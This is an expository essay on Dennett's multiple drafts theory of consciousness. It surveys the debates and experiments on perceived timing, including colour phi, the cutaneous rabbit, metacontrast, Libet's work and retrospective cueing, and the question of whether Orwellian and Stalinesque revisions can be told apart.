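Suppose the woman now says, "It's five o'clock." A natural explanation is that she first decided what to say and then found the words. In *Intuition Pumps*, a chapter in Brockman (1996), Dennett says that even the best scientific model of speech worked like this. The psycholinguist Willem Levelt's diagram of a speaker began with a component called the Conceptualizer, which produces a message, such as that someone's feet are too big, and other components turn the message into a sentence. Dennett complained that this leaves out the hard part, which is how the Conceptualizer produces the message. He thought the Conceptualizer was the Central Meaner, or inner author, under another name.

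Dennett preferred the design of Pandemonium, an early artificial intelligence program by Oliver Selfridge. In it, many semi-independent subprograms, or "demons", competed to deal with each problem, and if the winner failed, another could take over. In Dennett's version for speech, bits of language compete to be spoken. For example, "Your feet are too big!" beats "Have you read any good books lately?", though no part of the speaker had chosen the insult beforehand. The speaker then hears what he said, doesn't correct it, and assumes he meant it.

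This avoids an inner author, but something still has to make apt remarks beat inept ones. In Selfridge's 1959 design for recognising patterns, a demon shouted louder the better its pattern matched the input, and a final "decision demon" picked the loudest. Picking the loudest takes no understanding, so the decision demon is not a Central Meaner. But every result passes through this single stage, so competition between demons does not by itself remove the centre. The standard for a match is also less clear for a remark than for a letter. A remark must suit the listener, the conversation so far and the speaker's aims, and *Intuition Pumps* does not explain how the competition takes all of these into account.

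### The Joycean machine

The woman may have counted the strokes by silently saying "one, two, three, four" to herself. Dennett needed to explain how a brain in which many demons work in parallel could produce a sequence that goes one step at a time.

Dennett borrowed the idea of a virtual machine from computer science. Software can make a computer behave like a different kind of machine, such as a word processor, without changing its circuits. He thought that people likewise run a serial machine on the brain's parallel hardware, and he called this machine "Joycean" after the streams of thought in James Joyce's novels.

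In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett imagined how people could have begun talking to themselves, without claiming it happened that way. An early human asks for help when nobody else is around, hears her own question and finds herself answering it. One part of her brain had information that another part needed, and the spoken question connected them. With practice she could do the same thing silently.

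Dennett held that no single component of the brain produces the train of thought. It comes from a succession of coalitions among specialist circuits, which evolved for jobs such as ducking, grasping, recognising faces and picking berries. People recruit these circuits for new tasks through small habits of thought. They discover some of these habits themselves and take many from their culture, mostly through language. In Dennett's later work, as Vicente (2018) explains in *How Far Does the User Illusion Go?*, learning to put thoughts into words is like downloading an app. This skill lets people ask themselves whether their reasoning is any good, or whether they should do what they are about to do. The comparison makes the software sound more independent of the brain than it is. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that the Joycean machine needs the right kind of low-level noise from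 whatever it runs on to produce the right variations.

Dennett had earlier found a similar idea in the psychologist Julian Jaynes, who argued that human consciousness arose in historical times, long after language. Ned Block objected that Jaynes had confused consciousness with the concept of consciousness. People were conscious before they had a concept of it, Block said, just as there was gravity before Newton. In *Julian Jaynes's Software Archeology*, Dennett replied that some things cannot exist before their concepts do. Nobody could have money or play baseball without a concept of money or baseball, and he thought consciousness might be like that.

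The reply is plausible for some of what the woman does, since she could hardly wonder whether she had counted correctly without a concept of counting. A dog asleep in the hall has no such concepts, but the clock might still wake it. The Joycean machine is a promising theory of how people think in steps and examine their own thoughts, but it is much less promising as an account of hearing a clock.

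### From tenets to conclusions

In 1996 Kathleen Akins reduced the multiple drafts model to six tenets to try to work out how much of it is science and how much is philosophy.

1. The brain carries out all perception and thought through parallel processes that interpret and elaborate what the senses deliver.
2. Content fixations are spread across the brain, and each has a precise place and time.
3. The brain has to detect each feature only once.
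4. Over time, these discriminations produce something like a narrative, which many processes continually edit.
5. Probing at different intervals produces different narratives.
6. Each narrative gives a sequence of events from an observer's point of view.

Akins thought the model's tenets were vague and, like most early guesses in a young science, probably not quite true, but she saw nothing strange in them. From these tenets, Dennett concluded that conscious events have no exact time of occurrence, and that there is no difference between how things seem in experience and how they are. He also held that over very short periods there is no difference between changing a perception and changing the memory of it. Like many other readers, Akins could not see how the tenets led to such radical conclusions.

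In *Caveat Emptor* Dennett explained that he had left the model vague partly on purpose, so that critics could not fault him for choosing the wrong details. He nevertheless called it "not only testable but tested" on one crucial point, the absence of a finish line in the brain. He also mentioned V. S. Ramachandran, who used his knowledge of two pathways in the visual system to predict a new illusion, in which a stationary patch of colour seems to move. This is good evidence that brain science can predict experiences nobody has yet had, but not for multiple drafts in particular, since someone who believed in the Cartesian theatre could have made the same prediction from the same pathways.

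Akins supplied the missing steps, and Scotti (2017), in *Dennett against Cartesian Materialism*, follows her reconstruction. One step is philosophical and applies the distinction between content and vehicle to time. The brain can represent one event as coming before another without representing it first. The other step is empirical and draws on David Van Essen's work on the macaque visual system. After the earliest stages of vision, separate modules process shape, colour, position and movement at the same time, and most connections between them run in both directions. We could time each module's result, but no module has the further job of generating a conscious experience, so there is no such event to time.

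The repair makes the argument much clearer. The anatomy is less decisive than Scotti suggests. He describes the modules as connected in a non-hierarchical way, but Van Essen and Daniel Felleman's 1991 map of the macaque's visual areas arranges them in a hierarchy. Dennett's model can accept a hierarchy as long as no area at the top receives everything and displays it.

The philosophical step leaves a larger gap, because it shows only that the timing of experiences *need not* match the timing of the brain events that represent them. Dennett concludes that experiences have no exact timing, and to reach that conclusion he must also assume that a content does not become conscious at a particular moment. He holds that a content is conscious because of its later effects, which build up gradually. People can accept his picture of the brain without accepting this view of what consciousness is. The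 philosopher Sonia Sedivy similarly argued that the pandemonium model of the brain need not serve Dennett's attempt to explain consciousness in purely material terms. O'Brien and Opie, who think that a content becomes conscious as soon as the brain explicitly encodes it, could accept all six tenets and still give every experience an exact time.

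## How experienced order can differ from the order of brain events

The repaired argument for the multiple drafts model assumes that the brain can represent one event as earlier than another without representing it first. Sentences can do this: "She locked the door after feeding the cat" mentions the locking first, although the feeding happened first. Word order is a property of the vehicle, while the order of events is part of the content. Dennett and Kinsbourne thought the brain could separate the two in the same way, so that a brain event at one time could represent something as happening at another.

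### Letters and soundtracks

Dennett and Kinsbourne also used the Battle of New Orleans to illustrate this difference. Suppose a British commander in Calcutta gets a letter about the battle, then a few weeks later gets one about the earlier peace treaty. If both letters give dates, he can work out that the treaty came first and act accordingly, so the order in which he believes the events happened can differ from the order in which he read about them.

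The brain could work out the order of events without giving each one a time stamp. Dennett and Kinsbourne compared this to a film editor working with lengths of soundtrack that have no time markings. She slides each one along the picture until the voices match the lips and the bang matches the slamming door. This takes very little understanding, and an editor who knew no Japanese could do it for a Japanese film, though more slowly. She can also finish the third scene before starting the second without changing their order in the film.

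The obvious weakness of the comparison with film editing is that an audience eventually watches the film in order, whereas Dennett and Kinsbourne thought the brain could do without such a viewing. Film editing makes it plausible that the brain can process events out of order, but it gives no reason to think that nobody watches the result.

The brain has limited time to do this, just as the commander's inference comes too late if he has already attacked an American ship. The temporal control window is the period in which information can still affect the action that depends on it. If you knock a glass off a table, it hits the floor about 0.4 seconds later, and your brain has to register the fall early enough for your hand to catch it. Within that window, it doesn't matter whether your brain registers the glass's colour before or after its movement.

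### Mellor's objection

The philosopher D. H. Mellor thought that perceiving the order of events was different from working it out. In *Real Time* (1981), he argued that when someone sees one event come before another, seeing the first must affect how she sees the second, since otherwise she would have no reason to see the second as later. Causes come before their effects, so she must see the first event first. Mellor concluded that "perceptions of temporal order need temporally ordered perceptions". He thought time was unique in this respect, since nobody needs anything red or square in her head to see a red square.

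The commander in Calcutta is no counterexample, because he infers the order of the treaty and the battle without perceiving either.

Dennett and Kinsbourne replied that Mellor was right about an early stage of perception. Two films, one of a spot jumping from left to right and one of it jumping from right to left, may differ only in the order of two frames shown about 42 milliseconds apart. Some circuit in the visual system has to respond to that difference, so the signals must keep their order until they reach it. But once the circuit has registered "left to right", the brain can store or use this information without running through the two positions again.

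Mellor could answer that having information about a movement is not the same as seeing it. But his own argument assumes that the person sees the two events in separate perceptions. It does not rule out the possibility that her brain registers both events and then, in a single later step, registers that one followed the other. In that case, she might perceive the order without having had two perceptions in that order.

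### A spot that changes colour too soon

When two nearby lights flash one after the other, people often see a single moving light. Psychologists have described this effect, called phi, since at least 1912, and moving pictures depend on it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the lights had different colours, and Kolers and Michael von Grünau published the answer in 1976.

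In the version that Dennett made famous, a red spot lights up for 150 milliseconds, the screen stays dark for 50, and then a green spot lights up for 150. According to Scotti, the spots are four degrees of visual angle apart, which is about two thumb-widths at arm's length. People report seeing one spot that moves across the screen and abruptly turns from red to green about halfway. When Kolers and von Grünau used two different shapes instead of two colours, the change looked gradual.

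The halfway point never lit up, and nothing on the screen was green until 200 milliseconds after the red spot appeared. Before then, the brain had no information about which way the spot would seem to move or what colour it would become. The viewer's visual system must therefore have registered green at the far end before it could represent the spot as turning green on the way. But she reports that the spot changed colour before it arrived.

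Experiences of colour phi vary more than the standard description suggests. The timing and spacing that produce it differ from person to person, and some people see a mixture of the two colours. The vision scientist Michael Bach notes in the online demonstration *Colour Phi Phenomenon* that only some observers see any motion, and that he is "quite uncertain" what he sees himself. There is also evidence that the brain represents intermediate colours, although people usually report an abrupt change. A target shown on the spot's apparent path is harder to see if its colour lies between those of the two spots.

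Kanai et al. (2007), in *Dynamic evolution of Motion Perception*, think the brain probably builds up its representation of any moving object gradually, as signals pass back and forth between brain areas. If so, it may be misguided to look for the instant when the brain inserts a moving spot, because the motion would emerge over time.

### A rabbit on the arm

The cutaneous rabbit, which the psychologists Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick described in 1972, raises the same puzzle for touch. A person rests an arm on a table, with small mechanical tappers at two or three places along the arm. The tappers might deliver five taps at the wrist, two near the elbow and three on the upper arm, with 50 to 200 milliseconds between taps. The person feels a series of hops along the arm, many of them in places where nothing touched the skin.

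The taps seem to move away from the wrist starting with the second, although the first five all land there. To test whether people feel this because they expect the taps to move, Geldard and Sherrick included catch trials in which they delivered only the wrist taps. On these trials people felt all five at the wrist, so where they feel the second tap depends on whether the later taps arrive. If the taps come every 50 milliseconds, the first tap at the elbow lands 200 milliseconds after the second tap at the wrist.

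Illusory taps can be very hard to distinguish from real ones. In a later experiment, 16 people paid attention to the middle of the forearm and reported whether they felt a tap there. When three taps came 100 milliseconds apart, they reported one in the middle 88% of the time if the second tap landed there, and 83% of the time if the first two landed at one end and the third at the other. Some of these answers may have been guesses, since people might assume that anything moving from one end to the other must pass through the middle. They still reported some illusory taps at intervals of 400 milliseconds, which is too slow for the usual illusion.

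Geldard and Sherrick suspected that the illusion came from interactions within the brain's map of the skin. Brain scans have since shown activity in that map at the point corresponding to the untouched skin, but these scans are far too slow to show whether the activity came before or after the final tap. The map cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not include objects outside the body. Bownds (2010), in *cutaneous rabbit hops outside of body*, describes an experiment by Miyazaki and colleagues in which people held a stick between their index fingers and the taps seemed to hop along it.

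### Why the taps move

When a later stimulus changes how people perceive an earlier one, psychologists call it postdiction. The cutaneous rabbit can be explained without any influence from the future. The brain has uncertain information about where each tap landed, and it can use the later taps to improve its estimate of the earlier ones.

Goldreich and Tong (2013), in *Prediction, Postdiction, and Perceptual Length Contraction*, modelled this mathematically. Their Bayesian model combines sensory evidence with an expectation about what is likely. People can locate a touch on the forearm only to within about a centimetre. Goldreich and Tong assumed that the brain also expects things that touch the skin to move slowly, perhaps after a lifetime of contact with clothes that mostly stay still. Two taps far apart in quick succession would mean a fast movement, so the model's estimate puts them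 closer together than they felt at first.

For two taps, the model gives

*perceived distance = sensed distance ÷ (1 + 2(τ/t)²)*

Here *t* is the time between the taps, and *τ* (tau) is the error in locating a tap divided by the typical speed the brain expects. With an error of 1 centimetre and a typical speed of 10 centimetres per second, *τ* is 0.1 seconds. The formula includes the 2 because both taps contribute an error to the sensed distance.

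When the taps land 10 centimetres apart, the model predicts a perceived distance of about 3.3 centimetres if they are separated by 0.1 seconds, 6.7 centimetres at 0.2 seconds and 9.8 centimetres at one second. The formula closely fits measurements from several experiments, although Goldreich and Tong adjusted only one number, *τ*. The model also helps explain the illusion. If most movements on the skin are slow, as the model assumes, an observer who underestimates distances in this way will be more accurate on average than one who relies on the raw sensation.

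Where a tap is felt can depend on later taps (postdiction) and on earlier ones (prediction). When two taps at one place come just before two at another, the second and third taps seem to shift towards each other. When experimenters asked people to concentrate on one end of the forearm, both taps seemed to shift towards that end. In the model, this happens because attention makes the location of the nearby tap more certain, so that tap seems to shift less and the other more.

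People also tend to overestimate the time between rapid taps. An earlier version of the model, which Goldreich (2007) presented in *A Bayesian Perceptual Model Replicates the Cutaneous Rabbit*, reproduced both this effect and the change in experienced distance.

Goldreich and Tong's calculation resembles the film editor's work because it settles the positions of the taps by finding the best overall fit. The order in which the brain does the arithmetic does not matter. But the model describes only what the brain concludes from the taps, not how neurons reach that conclusion or when the person feels anything, so someone who believes in a Cartesian theatre could accept all of it.

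### Colour phi in an artificial network

Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021), in *The color phi phenomenon*, asked what kind of circuit could put events in the wrong order. They first built a network of four simulated neurons in two chains, one for each of two stimuli. The second neuron in each chain responds slowly, and each stimulus also inhibits the slow neuron in the other chain. If the second stimulus arrives while the first chain is still building up its response, it delays that response enough that the network responds to the second stimulus before the first.

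To model colour phi, Keuninckx and Cleeremans used a network of 200 simulated neurons with random connections. The network received red or blue spots on the left, in the middle or on the right, and had one output for each position and each colour. They adjusted only the weights leading to the outputs, to make the network identify single spots correctly. They deliberately excluded from the training any direct jump from one side to the other with a change of colour.

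Keuninckx and Cleeremans then showed the network a red spot on the left followed by a blue spot on the right, at shorter and shorter intervals. When the interval was short enough, the outputs for "middle" and "blue" briefly came on together before the output for "right" did, as if a blue spot were passing through the middle. They attributed this to information about colour and position travelling through the network at different speeds. They concluded that colour phi may be a side effect of how such systems process signals and may have nothing to do with consciousness in particular.

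Of the 100,000 random networks tested, only 1,867 produced the effect. The researchers could not find any general feature that set these networks apart, and they did not compare the timing with data from people. The experiment shows that a network can produce something like colour phi without a mechanism designed for it, but it does not explain why the illusion is so much more common in people than in random networks.

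The network also bears on Mellor's claim. Its outputs come on in the order in which a person would report the events, with blue in the middle first and blue on the right second. Keuninckx and Cleeremans compare the output layer to the Cartesian theatre, and argue that if perception is physical, some activity in the brain must correspond to what the person perceives. Dennett could agree that some activity must carry the content "it turned blue before it arrived", but he would deny that the activity has to happen in that order, just as the sentence "it arrived after it turned blue" mentions the arrival first. The network is an example of how the brain could produce the illusion through a late series of events in the experienced order, but it doesn't establish that human brains do it that way.

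A fixed difference in processing speed between colour and motion is unlikely to explain the errors people make about their order. A colour change at the exact moment an object starts to move can seem to come before the movement. An abrupt colour change partway along the path can seem to come late, as Gauch and Kerzel confirmed in *Perceptual asynchronies between color and motion at the onset of motion*. If colour took a fixed time longer to process than motion, the size and direction of the error would not depend on when the change happened.

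### How long the brain can wait

Some mismatches in timing are much longer than those in colour phi. *Changing objects lead briefly flashed ones* (2000) describes an experiment in which one disc gradually changed colour while another flashed. The changing disc looked further along in its change than a flashed disc of the same colour, by an average of 394 milliseconds. The colours that came after the flash may have affected what people saw, which would be postdiction. But the result could also occur because the brain processes gradual changes faster than sudden flashes, so it is weaker evidence for postdiction than the catch trials.

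Leila Drissi-Daoudi, Adrien Doerig and Michael Herzog reported clearer evidence in 2019. They showed people a line, then pairs of lines further and further out on each side, which looked like two streams moving apart. If one line had a small sideways break, the later lines in the stream seemed to have the break too. If two lines had breaks, people saw the two combined and could not report either one separately, even when they tried. Breaks combined over periods of up to 450 milliseconds, depending on the person.

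These experiments show that people's reports about one moment can depend on what happens a few hundred milliseconds later. They also support Dennett and Kinsbourne's view that experienced order is "a product of the brain's interpretational processes", at least over such short periods. They are strong evidence against a theatre in which sights and touches appear as soon as the senses deliver them and then stay unchanged in memory. However, a theatre in which nothing appears until the brain has finished its revisions could still produce all of these reports.

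According to Keuninckx and Cleeremans, Herzog and his colleagues propose that the brain first combines information unconsciously, then makes the whole result conscious at once. The features it works out unconsciously include labels for time. A label could represent a movement as lasting 50 milliseconds without itself lasting 50 milliseconds, so the theory distinguishes how long an event seems to last from how long the brain's representation of it lasts, as firmly as Dennett did. But the theory also includes a single moment when everything becomes conscious, which is the kind of finish line Dennett rejected.

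## Was the experience altered, or only the memory of it?

A brain with a Cartesian theatre could produce colour phi in two ways. It could delay the experience until it had registered the green spot, then present a single moving spot that changes colour halfway across the screen. Or it could present the red and green spots as they appeared, with nothing moving between them, and afterwards replace the viewer's memory with a false one. Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that there is no fact about which happens, and many of their critics thought this went too far.

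### A woman remembered with glasses

Dennett introduced the distinction with an everyday mistake. A long-haired woman without glasses jogs past you. You once saw a short-haired woman with glasses, and you mix the two up. When someone asks about the jogger a minute later, you sincerely say that she was wearing glasses.

Perhaps you saw her correctly, and the older memory contaminated the new one about a second later. Dennett called this an Orwellian revision, after the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which rewrites the historical record. Or perhaps the older memory interfered while your brain was still processing the sight of her, so you hallucinated the glasses as she ran by and have remembered the hallucination accurately ever since. Dennett called this a Stalinesque revision, after Stalin's show trials, where the court record could be an accurate account of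 false evidence.

Over a second or more, evidence can distinguish an altered experience from an altered memory. If you told a friend "no glasses" as the woman passed, you probably saw her correctly and misremembered her later. But Dennett thought that over a few hundred milliseconds "the question *Orwellian or Stalinesque?* loses its force". *Reporting dream experience* compares this passage with his earlier work on dreams, where he pointed out that people might have their dreams during the night or might simply wake with memories of dreams they never had, and that both would seem the same to them in the morning.

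### Pressing a button for red

On the Stalinesque account, the viewer's experience of colour phi must lag at least 200 milliseconds behind the screen, because her brain has to wait for the green spot.

Dennett and Kinsbourne considered a test that seems to rule out the idea that people experience the red spot only after the brain has registered the green one. People are told to press a button as soon as they experience a red spot. Their responses should be just as fast when a green spot is about to follow as when the red spot appears alone. Deliberate responses are already about as fast as nerves and muscles allow, which leaves little room for a hidden delay of 200 milliseconds. The brain must then have started the press before it registered the green spot.

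A defender of the Orwellian account will say that this settles the matter. The viewer was following an instruction to press when she experienced red, so she must have experienced a stationary red spot. She then experienced a stationary green one, and her brain replaced both memories with the memory of a moving spot. On this account, if she insists that the spot was moving from the start, she is misremembering.

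A defender of the Stalinesque account can reply that she pressed the button before she was conscious of anything red. The instruction had prepared her brain to respond to red, and her brain did so unconsciously while it was still editing what she would see. She remembers her experience correctly, and her only mistake is to think that it made her press the button.

Changing the type of response does not settle the question. The commentator Wasserman pointed out that Kolers and von Grünau's subjects had turned a knob to match what they saw instead of describing it. Dennett and Kinsbourne answered that a knob setting is also a statement, more precise than a sentence but just as much a product of whatever editing came before it.

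### The argument that there is no fact

The argument goes as follows.

1. The two accounts agree about what appeared on the screen, when each part of the brain registered it, and when the brain concluded that the spot had moved.
2. They also agree about everything the viewer does and says, including when she presses the button.
3. She can't decide between them by reflecting on her experience, because both leave her with the same memory of a spot that turned green halfway across.
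4. They therefore differ only about whether she became conscious of the red spot before or after her brain revised it.
5. If neither she nor anyone else could ever detect this difference, it is not a real difference.

The commentators on *Time and the Observer* generally accepted that the brain has no central place for consciousness, and that it may represent an event at one time as having happened at another. But several rejected the conclusion. William Lycan, Robert Van Gulick and others accused Dennett and Kinsbourne of verificationism, the view that a claim nobody could check is neither true nor false. Scotti reports that the philosopher William Seager called it "micro-verificationism" because Dennett applied it only to periods of a few hundred milliseconds.

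The fifth step is doubtful as a general principle. Either Julius Caesar sneezed on the morning of his tenth birthday or he didn't, although no trace of the answer survives. Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published the paper, thought there was likewise a fact about when an experience happens. In a passage that Dennett and Kinsbourne quote, he accepted that we can't check whether an experience really happened when it seemed to, but called this "a methodological problem, not a metaphysical one".

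Dennett's defenders can say that experience is a special case. A witness could have recorded Caesar's sneeze, but even a complete record of every neuron would not settle the dispute over colour phi. An experience is also supposed to be how things are for someone. If the viewer could have had either of two quite different experiences without it ever making any difference to her, it is hard to see how they differed *for her*.

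The obvious answer is that it did make a difference to her at the time, even though she can't tell later. The philosopher Susan Hurley replied that this treats consciousness as a series of separate instants, each with its own definite content, which Dennett and Kinsbourne deny. She is right that the answer assumes this, but Dennett and Kinsbourne can't just assume the opposite, so the fifth step needs other support.

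Whenever your eyes move, the image of the room sweeps across your retinas, yet you seem to see a steady room. Someone could claim that you are conscious of the sweep every time but immediately forget it. If experiences can vanish without trace, nothing you say could refute this. Dennett and Kinsbourne rightly called the hypothesis "insanely radical". But a critic can reject it as needlessly complicated without denying that there is a fact about whether it is true. Scientists often choose the simpler of two theories that fit the same data, and they might choose between the Orwellian and Stalinesque accounts in the same way.

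### Before or after going bald

In their reply to the commentators, Dennett and Kinsbourne gave a version of the argument that does not need the fifth step. A revision can come before or after the start of consciousness only if that start has a time at least as precise as the revision's. Suppose a man buys a hat during the ten years in which he loses his hair. We could know how many hairs he had on every day of his life and still be unable to say whether he bought the hat before or after going bald. Accepting this does not require verificationism, because the problem is that "going bald" does not pick out a moment.

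Dennett and Kinsbourne thought that there is no exact moment when a content becomes conscious. They suggested that a content becomes conscious by joining the dominant activity in the cortex for long enough. Suppose one joins briefly and fades before the person can report it. On the Orwellian account, it lasted long enough for her to be conscious of it, and she then forgot it. It may instead have faded too early for her to be conscious of it at all, but nothing in the brain fixes how long it had to last.

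Harnad suggested that a simpler experience, a sudden thought of a pink elephant, surely begins at some definite moment. Dennett and Kinsbourne replied that the brain still has to put the thought together, since one part of the brain may supply "pink" and another "elephant" at slightly different times. The thinker could have become conscious of the two ideas separately and then joined them, or conscious only of the combination. The thought would seem equally simple to her either way.

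This version is much stronger than the one that relies on verification, but it depends on an assumption about the brain. If contents become conscious abruptly, and the revisions happen clearly before or after that, the question has an answer even if we never learn it.

The argument also does not depend on the multiple drafts model. *Awareness, mental phenomena, and consciousness* (1996) claims that analysing mental phenomena is enough to dissolve the distinction. Dennett and Kinsbourne welcomed similar support from Hurley and from David Rosenthal, who both blamed the distinction on the assumption that consciousness is intrinsic to a mental state, so that the state has it regardless of its relations to anything else. Many of Dennett's critics keep that assumption, so they think the perception of the red spot either was conscious before the revision or was not.

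### The disc that disappears

Dennett and Kinsbourne also applied the argument to metacontrast. An experimenter flashes a disc for about 30 milliseconds, followed by a ring that fits closely around where the disc was. People say they saw only the ring, but if they have to guess whether there were one or two stimuli, they do much better than chance.

On the Stalinesque account, the ring stopped the disc from reaching consciousness, and the guesses drew on unconscious information. On the Orwellian account, people consciously saw the disc, which is why they guessed well, but the ring wiped out nearly all memory of it. The philosopher Patricia Churchland had distinguished "masking in the usual sense" from "blanking in short term memory". Dennett and Kinsbourne thought she might have meant these two possibilities, but noted that she didn't say how to tell them apart.

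Their own explanation was that the brain first registers only that something round has appeared. The outer edge of the disc is in almost the same place as the inner edge of the ring, so when clear evidence of a ring arrives, the brain concludes that there was only a ring. They saw no further question about whether the person was briefly conscious of the disc.

The philosopher Steven Todd argued in 2006 that they had described metacontrast inadequately and that their explanation did not fit the data. Masking is usually strongest when the ring appears 50 to 100 milliseconds after the disc, and weakens at shorter and longer intervals. An explanation based on two edges in the same place does not by itself predict this pattern.

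Todd also thought there were good theoretical reasons to prefer the Stalinesque account. If he is right, metacontrast gives little support to the multiple drafts model. But the timing of the effect is consistent with both accounts. A ring that appears 70 milliseconds after the disc might be most effective at blocking the disc from consciousness or at erasing it from memory, and the curve would look the same in either case.

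### When does a touch become conscious?

The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and Patricia Churchland had argued over a similar question about touch in 1981. Dennett and Kinsbourne used their exchange to show how the two accounts can lead researchers to talk past each other.

Libet studied patients who were awake during brain surgery. When he applied weak electrical pulses to the area of the cortex that handles touch, the pulses had to continue for about 500 milliseconds before a patient felt a tingle in the hand. He concluded that brain activity must also continue for up to 500 milliseconds after a pulse to the skin before the person consciously feels it.

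Libet then stimulated the left side of patients' cortex, which produces a tingle in the right hand, and shortly afterwards stimulated the skin of the left hand. If both sensations took about half a second to develop, patients should have felt the right hand first, but they reported feeling the left hand first. Libet proposed that the brain refers a skin sensation backwards in time, to the moment when the first signal from the skin reached the cortex.

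Some dualists took this to mean that the experience itself happened before the brain had finished producing it. Libet rejected dualism, and it makes better sense to read the result more mildly, as a sensation that occurs late but represents the touch as having happened earlier. In the same way, the letter about the treaty reached Calcutta late but described an earlier event.

Churchland doubted the half-second delay. She gave nine people a similar pulse to the skin and asked them to say "go" as soon as they felt it. They took 358 milliseconds on average. Preparing and speaking a word takes time, so she inferred that they had felt the pulse within about 200 milliseconds.

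Libet answered that people can start to speak in response to a stimulus before they are conscious of it. If he was right about the 500 milliseconds, Churchland's subjects said "go" about 140 milliseconds before they felt anything, although they had agreed to say it when they felt the pulse. The Stalinesque account of the button press relies on the same defence. Churchland's measurement could not settle the disagreement, because she took the prompt answer as a sign of consciousness and Libet took it as unconscious processing.

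Libet usually treated his own reading as the obvious one. In 1987 he asked whether we should believe what a subject reports or insist on "a conscious experience which he himself does not report". But in 1965 he had allowed that there might be an immediate, fleeting awareness that people don't retain, which is what the Orwellian account depends on. In a later study, patients with electrodes in the thalamus, a relay station for the senses, correctly guessed that they had received a brief stimulus although they reported no awareness of it. Libet wrote that they "had a memory of a brief stimulus". Dennett and Kinsbourne pointed out that a defender of the Orwellian account would say the same.

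Libet's data are weak evidence in any case. Dennett and Kinsbourne shared the common opinion that he had tested very few people, that his controls were inadequate, and that nobody had replicated the work.

### Experiments that try to separate the accounts

Christie and Barresi (2002), in *Using illusory line motion to differentiate misrepresentation (stalinesque) and misremembering (orwellian) accounts*, tried to test the distinction directly. If a dot flashes on a screen and a line then appears next to it all at once, the line seems to shoot out from the dot. They used a method Dennett had suggested for assessing consciousness, and asked people for judgements that reflected what they were aware of. In some conditions people could report the actual stimulus, and in others only the illusion. Christie and Barresi concluded that both misrepresentation and misremembering may occur, depending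 on the task and the stimulus.

Dennett can easily answer this, because different probes should produce different reports on the multiple drafts model. Critics of the experiment noted that the judgements concerned different aspects of the illusion at different times and did not contradict each other, so the brain need not have revised anything. A defender of the Stalinesque account can also answer, since a correct response may rest on unconscious information, as with the button.

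In 2013 the neuroscientist Claire Sergent and her colleagues asked whether people can come to see something after it has gone. They flashed a faint patch of stripes for 50 milliseconds on one side of a screen. Up to 400 milliseconds before or after the stripes, a circle on one side dimmed briefly, drawing attention to that side. When the circle on the same side as the stripes dimmed after they had gone, people were better at detecting the stripes and judging their tilt, and rated them as more visible. The researchers concluded that the late cue had made people conscious of stripes they would otherwise have missed. A reader commenting on Mind Hacks' *a retrospective editing of consciousness* (2013) asked whether the process was Stalinesque or Orwellian.

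Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, tried to answer this. Seventeen people turned a second patch of stripes until its tilt matched the one they had just seen. Someone who missed the stripes has to guess, so her errors will be spread evenly over all possible angles. Someone who saw them will make errors that cluster around zero. The researchers therefore treated the errors as a mixture:

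*distribution of errors = g × (even spread) + (1 − g) × (cluster around zero)*

*g* is the proportion of guesses, and the width of the cluster shows how precise the other answers are. Without a cue, *g* was about 45%. A guess falls within 45 degrees of the correct angle half the time. If people always got that close when they saw the stripes, about 78% of all answers would be within 45 degrees, which is near the 80% the researchers aimed for when they set the contrast.

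Thibault and colleagues reasoned that the late cue should make answers more precise if it only protects a fading memory, but should reduce the number of guesses if it makes people conscious of stripes they had missed. They found fewer guesses and no gain in precision. The cue still helped when it came 400 milliseconds after the stripes, although much less than at 100 milliseconds. They said this ruled out an effect on memory.

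The result rules out one kind of effect on memory. On the Orwellian account, people might see the stripes every time but sometimes forget them completely. A cue that prevented this forgetting would reduce guesses without making the remaining answers more precise. This is plausible because Weiwei Zhang and Steven Luck found in 2009 that memories of simple images can disappear all at once instead of gradually blurring, although over several seconds rather than a fraction of one. Thibault and colleagues also assumed that anyone who can't report a single faint patch did not consciously see it, which is reasonable but is exactly what the Orwellian account denies.

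Sergent, Stockart and colleagues (2024) have since studied the effect by recording the brain's magnetic fields. Such recordings could show when a cue revives the brain's trace of the stripes. But a defender of the Orwellian account could still say that the cue revived a memory of something the person had already seen.

The same choice arises for George Sperling's 1960 experiments, in which he briefly showed people three rows of letters. They could usually name only about four letters, but if a tone immediately afterwards indicated which row to report, they could name about three from that row, whichever it was. According to the standard interpretation described in *Perception and Iconic Memory* (2011), people consciously see at least nine letters and forget most of them before they can name them. This resembles the Orwellian account. Thibault and colleagues suggest that the tone may instead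 make people conscious of letters they had not yet consciously seen.

Sergent's group also had people do a task with the sounds in one ear while different sounds played in the other. *Retrospective Cueing Mediates Flexible Conscious Access to Past Spoken Words* reports that if people missed a word, directing their attention afterwards to where it had come from could still make them aware of it. As in Dennett's clock example, this leaves open whether people first became aware of the word when they got the cue, or had been aware of it earlier and forgotten it.

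In a more surprising experiment, the group's newest, Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026) followed a masked written word with a spoken one (*Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace*). According to a summary on preLights (2026), the written word appeared for only 12 to 48 milliseconds among other patterns, and the spoken word came about 200 milliseconds after it had gone. When the two words were related in meaning, people were better at detecting and identifying the written word, but no better at saying whether it had been in capitals. When the related word came before the written one, they were also better at saying whether it had been in capitals.

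The Orwellian account can readily explain this. People often remember what a sentence said but forget how it looked on the page, so a cue related in meaning might bring back only the meaning. The result also fits poorly with a simple version of the Stalinesque account, on which the brain finishes a picture before the person becomes aware of it, because the participants seem to have become aware of a word without any picture of it.

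Michel and Doerig discuss harder cases for the Orwellian account in *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*. If a red disc appears for 20 milliseconds and a green disc immediately replaces it for another 20, people report a single yellow disc. To explain this, a defender of the Orwellian account would have to say that people saw red, then green, and forgot both.

The brain can keep such information separate for much longer. In 2009 Frank Scharnowski and his colleagues showed people two pairs of lines in quick succession, each with a small sideways break, in opposite directions. People saw a single pair with an intermediate break. A magnetic pulse to the visual part of the brain changed which break had more influence on what they reported, even 370 milliseconds after the first pair appeared. The brain must still have held separate information about the two breaks, although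 people reported only the blend.

In experiments by Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog, people watched streams of lines and could identify the direction of a single break about 75% of the time. A second, opposite break reduced this to 50%, the level of chance, even when the researchers had told them where to look. On the Orwellian account, people clearly saw each break but forgot it before they could report it, even though they were trying to remember it.

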